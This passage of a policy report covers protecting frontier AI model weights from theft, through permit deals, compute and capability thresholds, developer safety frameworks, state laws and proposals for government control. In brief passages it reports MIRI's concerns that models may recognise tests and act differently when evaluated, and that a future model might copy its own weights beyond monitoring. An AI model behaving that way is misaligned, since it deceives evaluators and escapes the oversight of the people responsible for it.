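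IFP acknowledged that Title III projects had always gone through environmental review, so using emergency powers to waive it would break with past practice. Ben Della Rocca, who led the Biden White House's work on AI infrastructure, warned in ChinaTalk's *Energy*, an interview about the series, that a weak legal case invites lawsuits and further delay. The interviewer, Jordan Schneider, raised the possibility of a president sending all the turbines to a favoured company. Datta thought Congress could add safeguards when it next renewed the act.

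IFP suggested using rules on classified information to keep some environmental reviews from the public, which would make them harder to challenge in court. Secrecy is much harder to justify as a way to prevent lawsuits over a commercial power plant than as a way to protect the details of a site's defences, where it may be reasonable.

### Security conditions in other programmes

Government already attaches security conditions to infrastructure funding. In 2009 it required companies receiving grants to modernise the electricity grid to draw up cybersecurity plans. In a later grid programme, it told recipients that their investments should follow industry security standards and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

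The CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises American chip factories, is a closer precedent. Applicants had to show how they would protect manufacturing secrets and to certify that they would not expand certain advanced operations in countries such as China. The Commerce Department can demand regular reports and take money back from companies that break the conditions.

These programmes show that such conditions are legal and that companies will accept them. They are weaker evidence that the conditions would stop a state from stealing model weights, because NIST's framework is flexible and IFP gave no figures on whether the grid grants had reduced break-ins.

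### Would the offer change a company's choice?

A company that disliked the conditions could build abroad. Gulf states were offering cheap energy and capital, and Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Emirati AI company. IFP argued that foreign sites are easier for thieves to attack, further from the best engineers and exposed to changes in American export controls. The United States was also an attractive place to build. It had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, and American projects moved faster than those in most other countries.

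Developers could more easily avoid the conditions by building in the United States without federal help. The National Environmental Policy Act applies to projects that use federal land or money. A developer that put gas turbines on private land could often avoid both the federal review and the security requirements, though it would still need state and local permits. IFP therefore wanted government to offer, in part, relief from delays that companies face only when they deal with the federal government.

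The offer could be valuable to companies that did need help. The Carnegie Endowment estimated that a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. In the earlier example of two rival developers, buying protection left each of them $300 million worse off whatever the other did. Getting power a year sooner in return would be enough to make buying it worthwhile.

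The result is less clear for a real developer, because faster permits bring a one-time gain while security costs money every year. If the gain grows in proportion to size, saving a year on a 5-gigawatt cluster would be worth about $25 billion, or roughly $2 billion for each year of the 12-year life that Carnegie assumed. A cluster with a million chips, at IFP's $45,000 each, would cost about $11 billion a year over four years. The gain could therefore cover security that added nearly a fifth to that cost. It could not cover SL5 if Ladish was right that SL5 would take a third of a developer's budget, though SL4 would presumably cost less.

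The biggest gap in the plan is that weights can leave the zones. IFP expected developers to train models wherever power was available and run them for customers in data centres closer to those customers. A model trained in a well-guarded zone could soon have copies in ordinary data centres elsewhere, and a thief needs only one. IFP's later version covered the companies using the zones as well as the buildings in them, so government could have required developers to protect every copy, but IFP did not spell this out.

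Fist, who wrote the plan with Datta, had a partial answer. He told ChinaTalk that he expected developers to use their most powerful models internally at first, when fewer people and machines need access, and release them later. He thought thieves would probably get the models eventually, but that delaying them would still let American developers use the models first, for research and cyber defence.

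IFP did not say who would check that companies met the security requirements. Outside assessors could check compliance with CMMC and FedRAMP, but nobody had a test for the other requirements. Government would also lose much of its leverage once a power plant was running, since officials would be reluctant to shut it down over a security failure. Loans are easier to control because government can release them in stages. IFP wanted the Energy Department to do this with some energy loans as projects reached agreed milestones, which could include passing an attack test.

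### The order of January 2025

President Biden had already adopted part of this approach. On 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office, he signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). Its main measure opened Defense and Energy Department land to companies building very large data centres. Building there let companies bypass many state and local land-use rules but subjected them to federal environmental review.

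Fist said the order tied help with loans and permits to "strong security requirements", but in their paper he and Datta called these only an initial set and judged them insufficient to protect the most important American AI technology from theft. They also said the order did too little about slow permits and the shortage of turbines, and they objected to its clean power requirement because they thought gas would have to supply much of the electricity at first.

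The clean-power rule shows how each condition in such a bargain reduces the benefit that government is offering. A company that has to wait for a new kind of power plant gains less from a faster permit, so it has less reason to also accept expensive security.

IFP asked the Trump administration for a new order that would fix all three problems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Developing an AI Action Plan* also called for a replacement. President Trump instead revoked Biden's order on 23 July 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) objected to the "DEI and climate requirements" in Biden's order. Trump's new order offered faster permits and financial support, such as loans, grants and tax incentives, to projects including data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

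The revocation ended the earlier order's security conditions as well as its climate rules. If companies can get faster permits without promising better security, government has given up much of what IFP wanted it to offer in exchange.

The administration's AI plan, published the same day, called for new security standards for data centres used by the military and intelligence agencies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* pointed out that private developers needed the same protection.

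### What IFP proposes now

In its March 2025 advice on the AI plan, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) repeated the case for special compute zones and added a proposal for the Defense Department to build and run a pilot SL4 cluster. No AI training centre had reached SL4. Existing classified data centres kept secrets well but had not been designed to run huge numbers of AI chips at full speed. IFP also wanted a prize for enclosures that protect chips from tampering without slowing them down much.

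By August 2026 IFP had largely separated security from permits. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) proposed "special industrial zones" in places that volunteer to host data centres. Developers would still get faster permits, but in return they would have to provide benefits to the host community, such as guaranteed tax revenue or money for schools. They would also have to supply or pay for new power and protect other customers from the cost. Officials would consider security when choosing the zones, but developers would no longer have to protect weights in exchange for faster permits.

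The new terms reflect a change in what was holding up construction, which was now state and local opposition. Fist and colleagues cited a Gallup poll in which a large majority of Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their area, and New York had paused permits for the largest ones. Federal officials cannot offer a fast permit if the state or town blocks the project. A developer that already has to pay for a town's schools to win its support may resist paying for SL4 to get the same permit.

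Fist and colleagues wanted NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA to write guidelines for reaching SL4 or SL5 security. They also wanted government to build a prototype cluster, perhaps with chips donated by companies. They cited RAND's estimates that a small secure site for running trained models would cost $37 million to $50 million, and a larger one $277 million to $345 million. Either site would cost less than the $500 million that Carnegie thought a 100-megawatt data centre would lose from a year's delay.

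Government could afford such a site without making a deal with anyone. Like the pilot sites in Nevo's plan, it could house a model in an emergency. But the weights would have been on the developer's own systems until then, so a thief might already have copied them.

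## When should weight security become a legal duty?

A mandate is a legal duty with a penalty for breaking it, so developers can't decline it as they can faster permits, partnerships and free attack tests. Government therefore has to decide which models are dangerous enough to justify one. Researchers proposed two kinds of trigger. A compute threshold applies the duty to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold applies it to any model that shows a set level of dangerous ability in tests, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon.

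### What each threshold gets wrong

A developer can calculate training compute fairly easily from the number of chips, their speed, how much of that speed it manages to use, and how long training lasts. For example, 25,000 chips that can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40 percent of full speed, together do 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 116 days. The developer knows most of this before training starts, so it can have security ready before there are any weights to steal.

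The amount of compute also predicts a model's general ability fairly well, but the relationship changes over time. In *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, Scharre (2024) estimated that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every 8.4 months. At that rate, matching a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train in 2024 would take about 1.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in 2026, a seventh as many. The estimate is uncertain, and over the range Scharre gave, the later model might need 4 to 28 percent of the original compute. That entire range is well below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

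Chips are also getting cheaper. Scharre projected that the cost of a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would fall from $155 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2029. A fixed threshold would therefore apply to smaller and smaller companies while missing models as capable as those it originally covered.

A compute rule may also become less effective as developers respond to it. Commenters on *On the Gladstone Report*, a 2024 review of Gladstone AI's action plan, pointed out that a legal limit gives developers a reason to get more capability out of each operation. The more they succeed, the less accurately the number of operations indicates how dangerous a model is.

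A capability threshold measures danger more directly, but it relies on tests that may miss dangerous abilities. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024), which studies the risks of AI that is smarter than people, argued in its comment to NTIA on published weights that nobody could rule out such abilities even after training a model. Developers could not be sure that their tests brought out everything a model could do, that the test tasks represented the real dangers, or that they had thought of all the dangers. Users often discover new abilities later through better prompts or fine-tuning, and a thief could do the same. MIRI also cited signs that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus could recognise a test, which raised the possibility that models would behave differently during tests.

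Test results also arrive late, because developers save copies of a model partway through training and a thief can take one before it is tested. Anderljung and Barnhart suggested testing these copies during training, which would shorten the delay. Eliminating the delay would require predicting a model's abilities before training it. According to MIRI, Sam Altman of OpenAI has called such prediction a "fun guessing game".

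### Two models on the wrong side of a line

Suppose a law sets its compute threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and two developers each train a model. The first trains a general model with 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and then fine-tunes it on laboratory procedures. In tests, it helps people with no training in biology plan the production of a dangerous virus. The second developer uses 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a model that makes videos. In tests, it doesn't help with weapons or hacking.

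| Rule | Biology model | Video model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold alone | No duty | Must protect |
| Capability threshold alone | Must protect | No duty |
| Crossing either threshold | Must protect | Must protect |
| Crossing both thresholds | No duty | No duty |

The compute threshold misclassifies both models. If the duty applies only to models that meet both thresholds, the virus-planning model is left unprotected. If meeting either threshold is enough, the video company has to pay for security that does little for the public.

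A better rule would use a low compute threshold to decide which models need testing and a capability threshold to decide which need strong security. If the compute threshold were 10<sup>25</sup> operations, both developers would have to test their models, but only the biology model's developer would have to guard its weights against theft by a state. The video company would pay for the tests, which cost far less than that kind of security. Since the test results come after training, the law would also have to require some protection until then. And if the tests missed the biology model's abilities, its weights would be no safer than under the compute threshold alone.

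### What developers promised

Three leading developers adopted capability thresholds voluntarily. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, sorted models into "AI Safety Levels" and put the models of the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic promised to secure level 3 models so that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal their weights and states could do so only at significant expense. It also promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

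OpenAI published a first version of its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023. Under it, OpenAI would rate the risk from each model as low, medium, high or critical in several areas, including hacking and weapons. If a model reached a high rating before safeguards were applied, or looked likely to, OpenAI would strengthen its security against exfiltration by the time the model reached that rating.

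Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. It listed "critical capability levels" and a separate scale of security measures, but did not settle which measures each capability required. A revised version in February 2025 recommended roughly RAND's SL2 for a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. On RAND's scale, SL2 is not enough to stop a criminal group, let alone a state. Nevo took leading developers' public commitments, including DeepMind's, as evidence that they did not plan to secure their systems robustly.

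The policies have still had some effect. According to RAND, Google adopted stronger security after deciding that a version of its Gemini model was close to being able to help with damaging cyberattacks. Anthropic introduced its level 3 standard in May 2025 because it could not rule out that a new Claude model would help with biological weapons. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, so its decision is also an example of how a developer can respond to inconclusive tests.

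However, each company chooses its own thresholds, judges its own results and can rewrite the policy. RAND found that the published policies differed in how they assessed models, when they required more security and which measures they relied on. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposed giving an independent body legal authority to set standards for these policies and enforce them, possibly by fining developers and requiring them to get a licence before releasing a model.

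A law could make weight security a duty in two ways. It could require each developer to publish a policy and follow it, which makes promises binding but lets the developer decide how much to promise. Or it could set the thresholds and the minimum security itself, which does much more to stop a careless developer but requires officials to get the details right.

### The proposals compared

Most of the researchers who wanted a mandate preferred the second way. Two of their proposals, one from Anderljung and Barnhart and one from Harris and colleagues at Gladstone AI, appear earlier in this report. A third is in *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), recommendations to Congress from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, came closest to becoming law.

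| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Regulator | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and Barnhart, July 2023 | Potential for severe harm to public safety | Meet safety standards; a licence to develop could require protection from theft | Left open | Public naming, fines, loss of licence |
| Harris and colleagues, March 2024 | Compute tiers, with a test score as a backstop | Get a licence and safeguard the weights | A new Frontier AI Systems Administration | Damages, loss of licence, criminal penalties |
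| Future of Life Institute, June 2024 | Any one of several thresholds | Pass an independent audit of safety and security, and get a licence to distribute | A new federal authority | A ban on release, and liability for harm |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million | Reasonable protection, including against sophisticated attackers | California's attorney general | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, or 30 percent for repeat violations |

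Anderljung and Barnhart considered requiring a licence to develop a model as well as to release one, partly because someone could steal it before release. Their closest precedent was the American programme for dangerous germs and toxins. Laboratories that hold these must register, follow handling rules, screen the people with access and submit to inspections. The comparison suits model weights well, because possession alone creates a risk in both cases.

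They thought licences were justified only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. If a model posed severe risks that its developer could not reduce, they wanted the developer to withhold it from release, secure it from theft and consider deleting it.

Gladstone AI's plan measured safety by "breakout time", the time someone would need to train from scratch a model equal to the best existing one. In its example, the target was 18 months for a model like GPT-4. Stealing the weights would cut that time to almost nothing, so the plan could not work unless developers protected them.

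*On the Gladstone Report* describes the plan's example, in which stricter tiers began at 10<sup>23</sup>, 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers in the first of these tiers would also test their models on the MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, and a score of 70 percent would move a model up to the next tier. This is a version of the two-step rule, but the exam covers general knowledge, not dangerous abilities. It would also have gone out of date quickly, because, as Scharre noted, researchers replace such exams once models score 80 or 90 percent.

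The plan classed models in its highest tier as too risky to develop. The review estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would have put an existing product in that tier. It suggested starting the duty to protect weights at 10<sup>25</sup> operations or, more realistically, 10<sup>26</sup>. Gladstone AI replied that all its numbers were examples and that regulators should choose their own.

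The plan proposed the harshest penalties of the group. Developers would have a legal duty to safeguard their weights, and the most brazen or damaging violations could be crimes. TIME reported that the plan also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with jail time as a possible penalty. The agency could suspend licences in an emergency, and companies could sue for their losses if the emergency turned out not to justify the suspension.

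The Future of Life Institute tried to close the gaps in a compute threshold by adding other thresholds. Its example would cover a model that exceeded 10<sup>25</sup> operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens of training data or a set score on a test. This makes the rule harder to avoid but also extends it to some small models. A model with 8 billion parameters and 3 trillion training tokens would need an audit and a licence because of its data. Training it would take only about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, roughly a seventieth of the institute's compute threshold, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token.

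The institute's licence was for distributing a model, so a developer that used a powerful model only for its own research might not need one, though a thief would want that model just as much. The institute also wanted developers to train advanced models on chips with built-in security features, which could help protect models before they are distributed.

Scharre and MIRI focused more on the problems a mandate would have to address than on how to design one. Scharre thought rules on compute would work better alongside rules on models, such as export controls on some trained models. He was mainly concerned that AI capabilities spread as they get cheaper, and his summary did not mention theft. MIRI argued that developers should not be free to impose extreme risks on people without their consent, and that government should prevent releases against the public interest.

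MIRI wrote mainly about publishing weights but also discussed other ways they get out. It mentioned the leaks from Meta and Mistral and noted that weights are safer when a developer keeps them in fewer places. It also warned that a future model might copy its own weights to a place where nobody could monitor it. Limits on how fast data can leave a building would help against both this and theft.

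Like Microsoft in 2023, the campaign group ControlAI wants a regulator to issue licences. It proposes three kinds, including one for using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model.

### California's attempt

SB 1047 was the most specific of these proposals about theft. It would have required developers to have reasonable technical, physical and administrative protections against unauthorised access before training a covered model. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, including the risk from "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's term for patient, well-resourced attackers such as states. Developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and report any theft of weights to the attorney general within 72 hours.

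Courts would have had to decide much of what "reasonable" meant. A judge might have had to decide whether SL3 was reasonable protection against attack by a state when no developer had reached SL4, and NIST's new guidance would not have settled that question.

The largest fines applied to violations that caused harm, theft of property or an imminent threat to public safety. If a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations cost $155 million, as Scharre estimated, the maximum fine would have been about $15.5 million for a first violation and $46.5 million for a later one. Even these fines may be less than the cost of securing the weights.

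California's bill would not have covered the best models then in use. According to *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, by the law firm Fenwick, no publicly known model had used more than 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training by April 2024. The European Union's AI Act set a lower threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which existing models had reached. The act requires developers of models above that threshold to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

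Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones could be equally or more dangerous. The biology model in the earlier example is one such model. His objection is a better argument for adding a capability threshold than for having no mandate, because without a mandate the larger models go unprotected too.

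### Objections and replies

Newsom objected to the choice of models to cover. Others objected that a mandate would do more harm than good, most often because it would slow American companies and help their foreign rivals. According to *On the Gladstone Report*, Gladstone AI accepted that safety rules would slow American companies somewhat. But it argued that security rules help them compete overall, because a rival that can steal a model gets the benefit of the research without doing it. This is a good reply if the required measures stop thieves. A rule that added paperwork but didn't stop a state from stealing the model would slow the developer and still help its rival.

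According to the review, the best argument against regulation is that government is bad at it, and the plan had not answered that argument. Lobbyists and legislators can change a careful proposal beyond recognition, and large companies may learn to use the rules against smaller ones. Anderljung and Barnhart also worried about regulators who know less than the companies they oversee. They suggested hiring more AI experts, consulting independent ones, and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. These steps would help, but government would have to compete for experts with the developers, which pay far more.

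Rules also become outdated, as the compute threshold shows. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI told VentureBeat that the plan relied on trends he expected to last, such as growth in computing and better algorithms, and left the details for later. SB 1047 would similarly have let a state agency change the compute threshold starting in 2027. But a commenter on the review doubted that regulators would ever lower a threshold, because doing so would bring new companies under the rules and those companies would object.

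The case for waiting until government understands the risks better is weaker for theft than for most other risks, because nobody can recall a stolen model after learning that it is dangerous. Much of what protects weights is also useful whatever the model can do, so a mistake about its abilities wastes less of the effort. Opponents could still object that premature rules might be hard to change, as Anderljung and Barnhart acknowledged.

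Because tests are weak, the usual proposal is to treat doubtful models as dangerous. The Future of Life Institute wanted developers to have to prove that a model was suitable for release. Anderljung and Barnhart suggested extra limits for perhaps 12 months on models whose tests were inconclusive. During that time, the developer would watch for signs of new dangers and limit the transfer of weights to high-risk parties. The extra limits could end if no clear evidence of severe risks emerged. This approach is safer than trusting the tests, but it means spending money to protect some harmless models.

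Small companies would find a legal duty to secure weights harder to meet. RAND reported that many businesses with fewer than 50 employees regard the security rules for defence contractors as a serious barrier, and some avoid defence work because of them. Government has responded with free advice and training. Anderljung and Barnhart wanted subsidies for smaller developers, while SB 1047 exempted models that cost $100 million or less to train.

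### RAND's four regimes

RAND's 2025 study also rated four ways of applying security rules. The strictest was a mandate enforced by the proposed Commerce Department institute. The others were the FedRAMP extension for developers selling to federal agencies, certification by an industry consortium, and self-regulation with some government help.

| Regime | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
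|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Light |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, based on their case studies, 17 interviews and published work. None of the four arrangements existed for frontier AI in the form RAND described, so nobody could measure their results. The table mainly shows that RAND found no cheap way to get strong security from every developer. RAND did not say which arrangement was best, but it thought government standards might be justified if frontier AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter arrangements would make more sense if the risks were smaller.

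The middle two would bind only developers that chose to take part. RAND pointed out that the industry-run regimes for electricity and payment cards still depend on powers that government has authorised. An AI consortium would have to rely on reputation and pressure from other members.

In RAND's version of the enforced regime, the institute would sort developers into three tiers by compute. Developers with models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to defend against states and undergo regular audits and government attack tests. Those with models between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to meet a basic list of measures and undergo a yearly audit. Those with smaller models would register them and certify their own compliance.

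All developers would report significant break-ins within 72 hours, and employees could report violations confidentially. A company that failed an audit would first get a deadline to fix the problems, such as 30 days for a critical one. RAND's example fines started at $100,000, but those for the worst failures started at $10 million and could rise by $5 million a day, up to perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. The institute could also halt a company's training runs. In the regimes RAND studied, regulators rarely imposed serious penalties and mostly used the threat of them to get problems fixed.

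The fines would work best against large companies. A company with $20 billion in revenue would reach its $400 million limit after 78 days of daily penalties. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a very capable model could owe at most $1 million, so the power to stop its training would matter much more.

RAND's basic measures could resemble SL3, and its stricter goals could resemble SL3 to SL4. Even its strictest tier therefore did not aim for SL5, though RAND's own scale implies that the most capable states could defeat anything less. The lowest tier could be too strict, because it has no minimum size in RAND's example and a university with a small general-purpose model might have to meet something like SL3. Adding a minimum would easily fix this. RAND's tiers also depend entirely on compute, so the biology model in the earlier example would face only the basic measures.

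### What state laws now require

Congress has not passed a mandate of this kind, but three states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, kept SB 1047's compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but dropped most of that bill's security duty. Developers of models above the threshold must publish and follow a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how the company protects its unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders, but the law sets no minimum level of protection.

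SB 53 also has a large gap in its rules for reporting theft. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but stolen weights count as one only if the theft results in death or injury. A spy could copy a model and use it in secret for years without the developer having to report the loss. SB 1047 would have required developers to report the theft itself.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. That may be enough to make a large company publish a framework and keep to it, but it is far too little to make a company promise expensive protection that it would otherwise leave out.

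New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 called for reasonable protections against sophisticated attackers, much as SB 1047 had. Later changes agreed by the state brought it closer to California's law. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

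The revenue tests in California and New York spare small companies but are poorly suited to the risk of theft. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue could have one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the main duties.

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have annual independent audits beginning in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If the auditors examine security closely, they could give officials the first regular outside evidence of whether developers protect their weights as they say they do.

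## How did the proposals divide the work between government and developers?

The proposals from 2023 and 2024 explained what needed protecting and often called for government help, but hardly any assigned every part of the job, from writing the standard to punishing a company that ignored it. Few were as definite as Illinois, which settled who will check on large frontier developers by requiring independent audits.

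In the table, "shared" means the authors gave part of the task to government and part to developers, and "not addressed" means they clearly left the task out. A blank means their position is unclear. IFP's column includes the detailed plan it published in early 2025. The last column combines the public requests of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which did not always agree.

| Task | RAND (2024) | IFP | CNAS | CSET | Gladstone AI | Manhattan Institute | Developers |
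|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the standard | Not addressed | Government | | | Government | Government | Government |
| Pay | Not addressed | Shared | | | | | |
| Warn of threats | Not addressed | | Shared | | | | Shared |
| Vet staff | Shared | Shared | | | | | |
| Test defences | Developer | Government | | | | | Developer |
| Verify compliance | Not addressed | Not addressed | | | Government | | |
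| Punish failure | Not addressed | | | | Government | | Government |

Only 15 of the 49 cells assign the task to anyone. Some of the gaps are deliberate. Nevo and colleagues wrote RAND's 2024 study for AI companies and listed "better defining the roles of different actors" as future work. Their column marks vetting as shared only because they wanted counterintelligence agencies to help vet the few people closest to the weights. CNAS published the views of individual researchers, and only Vivek Chilukuri's request for a better way to exchange information clearly fits one of the seven tasks. CSET's contribution to the cyber agencies' general guidelines does not show how it would have divided the work.

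The developers' cell for vetting is blank because their statements were too general to show whether they covered it. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it was "continuing to invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards", according to VentureBeat. Those safeguards might include vetting, or they might only limit what staff can copy.

The proposals came closest to agreement on who should set the security standard. Everyone who took a clear position, including the developers, wanted government to set it, though Microsoft also offered to help write the rules.

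The plans give much less detail on how to check whether companies comply. A 2025 RAND study of seven American security regimes concluded that a regime needs a capable authority, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcing it. Regimes that neglected any of these had lower compliance and more frequent security gaps. Gladstone AI's plan comes closest to having all four, but its summary did not mention staff screening or attack tests. IFP offered both but did not say who would check the results. Under Gladstone AI's plan, a developer could therefore be punished for failing to stop a state attacker without having received the help it needed. Under IFP's plan, a developer could take the help and do little in return.

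### Who is best placed to do each task?

Most of the assignments give a task to whoever has the knowledge, legal power or money to do it, or the most to lose if it goes wrong. Intelligence agencies know more about foreign hackers than developers do, so they should warn developers. Only government can fine a company or check an engineer's name against classified records. Developers should pay for routine protection because they can afford it and would lose some of their lead if it failed. The public would bear much of the remaining harm, so it has a reason to pay for protection that developers would not buy for themselves.

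The proposals often assigned responsibility to different parties. Government has the legal power to investigate a spy, but much of the evidence is inside a company that officials cannot freely search. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, a follow-up to Gladstone AI's plan, Harris and Harris (2025) pointed out that American intelligence agencies do not spy on American companies, while China's are willing to. They concluded that China might at any given time know more than the US government about OpenAI's latest advances.

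One former researcher told Harris and Harris that developers were cracking down on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government. This is one person's account, and companies have ordinary reasons to stop staff from discussing trade secrets with outsiders. But if staff cannot talk to officials, the government depends on whatever the company chooses to report.

Who pays also affects who has a reason to act. In the earlier invented example, the developer would buy protection that cut the yearly chance of a theft from 10 percent to 2 percent only if government paid at least $340 million. Government could instead threaten to fine the developer after a theft, but the fine would have to be at least $4.25 billion ($340 million ÷ 0.08), because the protection reduces the chance of paying it by only 8 percentage points. RAND's example limit on fines, 2 percent of revenue, would allow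 one that large only for a company with more than $212 billion in revenue.

With inspections, the penalty could be much smaller. If inspectors could reliably tell whether the company had bought the protection, a fine of just over $340 million a year for not buying it would be enough. The company would also have less reason to hide a theft, since being robbed would not add to what it owed. A huge penalty for being robbed gives the company more reason to hide a theft, and often only the developer knows that one has happened.

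A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Harris and Harris that incentives matter more than awareness of the risk. He guessed that OpenAI's leaders knew China could easily breach their systems, but expected at most a light penalty from the government for bad security. He stressed that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking, but if he was right, better warnings would change very little.

### What if government took over?

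Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted government to do far more of the work than anyone in the table. In his proposal, Situational Awareness, a book-length series of essays from June 2024, he expected companies to build AI that surpassed people within a few years and China to then make stealing it a top priority.

Aschenbrenner thought developers could defend against ordinary economic espionage if they copied secretive trading firms. People had told him that they could destroy such a firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, yet the firms mostly keep their secrets. He thought developers would need the government's help to withstand an all-out effort by a state, because the government can vet staff intensively, threaten them with prison for leaking, and draw on the NSA's knowledge of state attacks. He admitted that the government's own security record was imperfect.

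Under his plan, researchers would work in rooms built for secret material, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran. He also wanted the data centres that run models to be as secure as those that train them, which would close the main gap in IFP's proposal for special compute zones.

His evidence that companies could not manage this alone was thin. He cited one unnamed security expert, whose estimate outsiders cannot check. The expert estimated that China could probably still steal the weights after a private crash programme to protect them, if stealing them were its top priority, and that getting the chance of theft below 10 percent would take something close to a government project.

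Aschenbrenner had a better answer to the complaint that strict security slows research. He argued that keeping a lead while working at 90 percent speed is better than working at full speed and losing everything to thieves. Even if strict security left a 20 percent chance of theft, the country would keep, on average, 72 percent of the value of its research (0.9 × 0.8), so the slowdown would be worthwhile if the chance of theft would otherwise be above 28 percent. This calculation assumes that a theft destroys the whole value of the lead, which is probably too pessimistic when models go out of date quickly.

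One of Aschenbrenner's historical examples partly weakens the case for government control. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and turned to heavy water, which Aschenbrenner says doomed their bomb project. But the secrecy came from one scientist persuading another, more than a year before the American government began a full-scale programme.

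*IV. The Project*, a later essay in the series, predicted that some form of government project would begin by 2027 or 2028. Leading developers would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, perhaps in a joint venture with cloud companies and the government, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The essay argued that, in a sense, security alone made a government project necessary. In June 2026 the Trump administration chose a much lighter arrangement of partnerships with willing companies.

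Aschenbrenner presented the project mainly as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner* disputes this, arguing that describing AI as a national security matter helps create the dangerous world he predicts. Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) questions the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's timetable. If powerful AI arrives later than he predicts, government has time to try less drastic measures first.

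He compared the developers' future relationship with the Pentagon to that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. This comparison also gives reason to doubt the project's security, because Chinese hackers stole designs for Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter through contractors.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, also wanted a large government programme but wrote much less about protecting it. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (November 2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every mental task. All 12 members backed the recommendation.

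USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the Pentagon give the supplies those companies needed a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of the queue. The report argued that the first country to gain a lead in certain technologies would shift the balance of power and profit for decades.

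The recommendation set no security conditions for weights. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reports that the Commission's proposals against Chinese espionage concerned matters such as investment in American biotech companies, technology imports and seats on company boards. Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch.

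Officials could write strict security terms into those contracts. Without such terms, the programme would speed up the creation of model weights worth stealing, and nobody would be responsible for protecting them. Even the original Manhattan Project, with the Army in charge of security, lost bomb designs to Soviet spies.

The main objection, made in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, was that the Commission had called for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence". Later testimony to the Commission gives this some support. Lohn (2026) said that American companies were racing to build the most capable AI regardless of cost, while China appeared to be running a different race.

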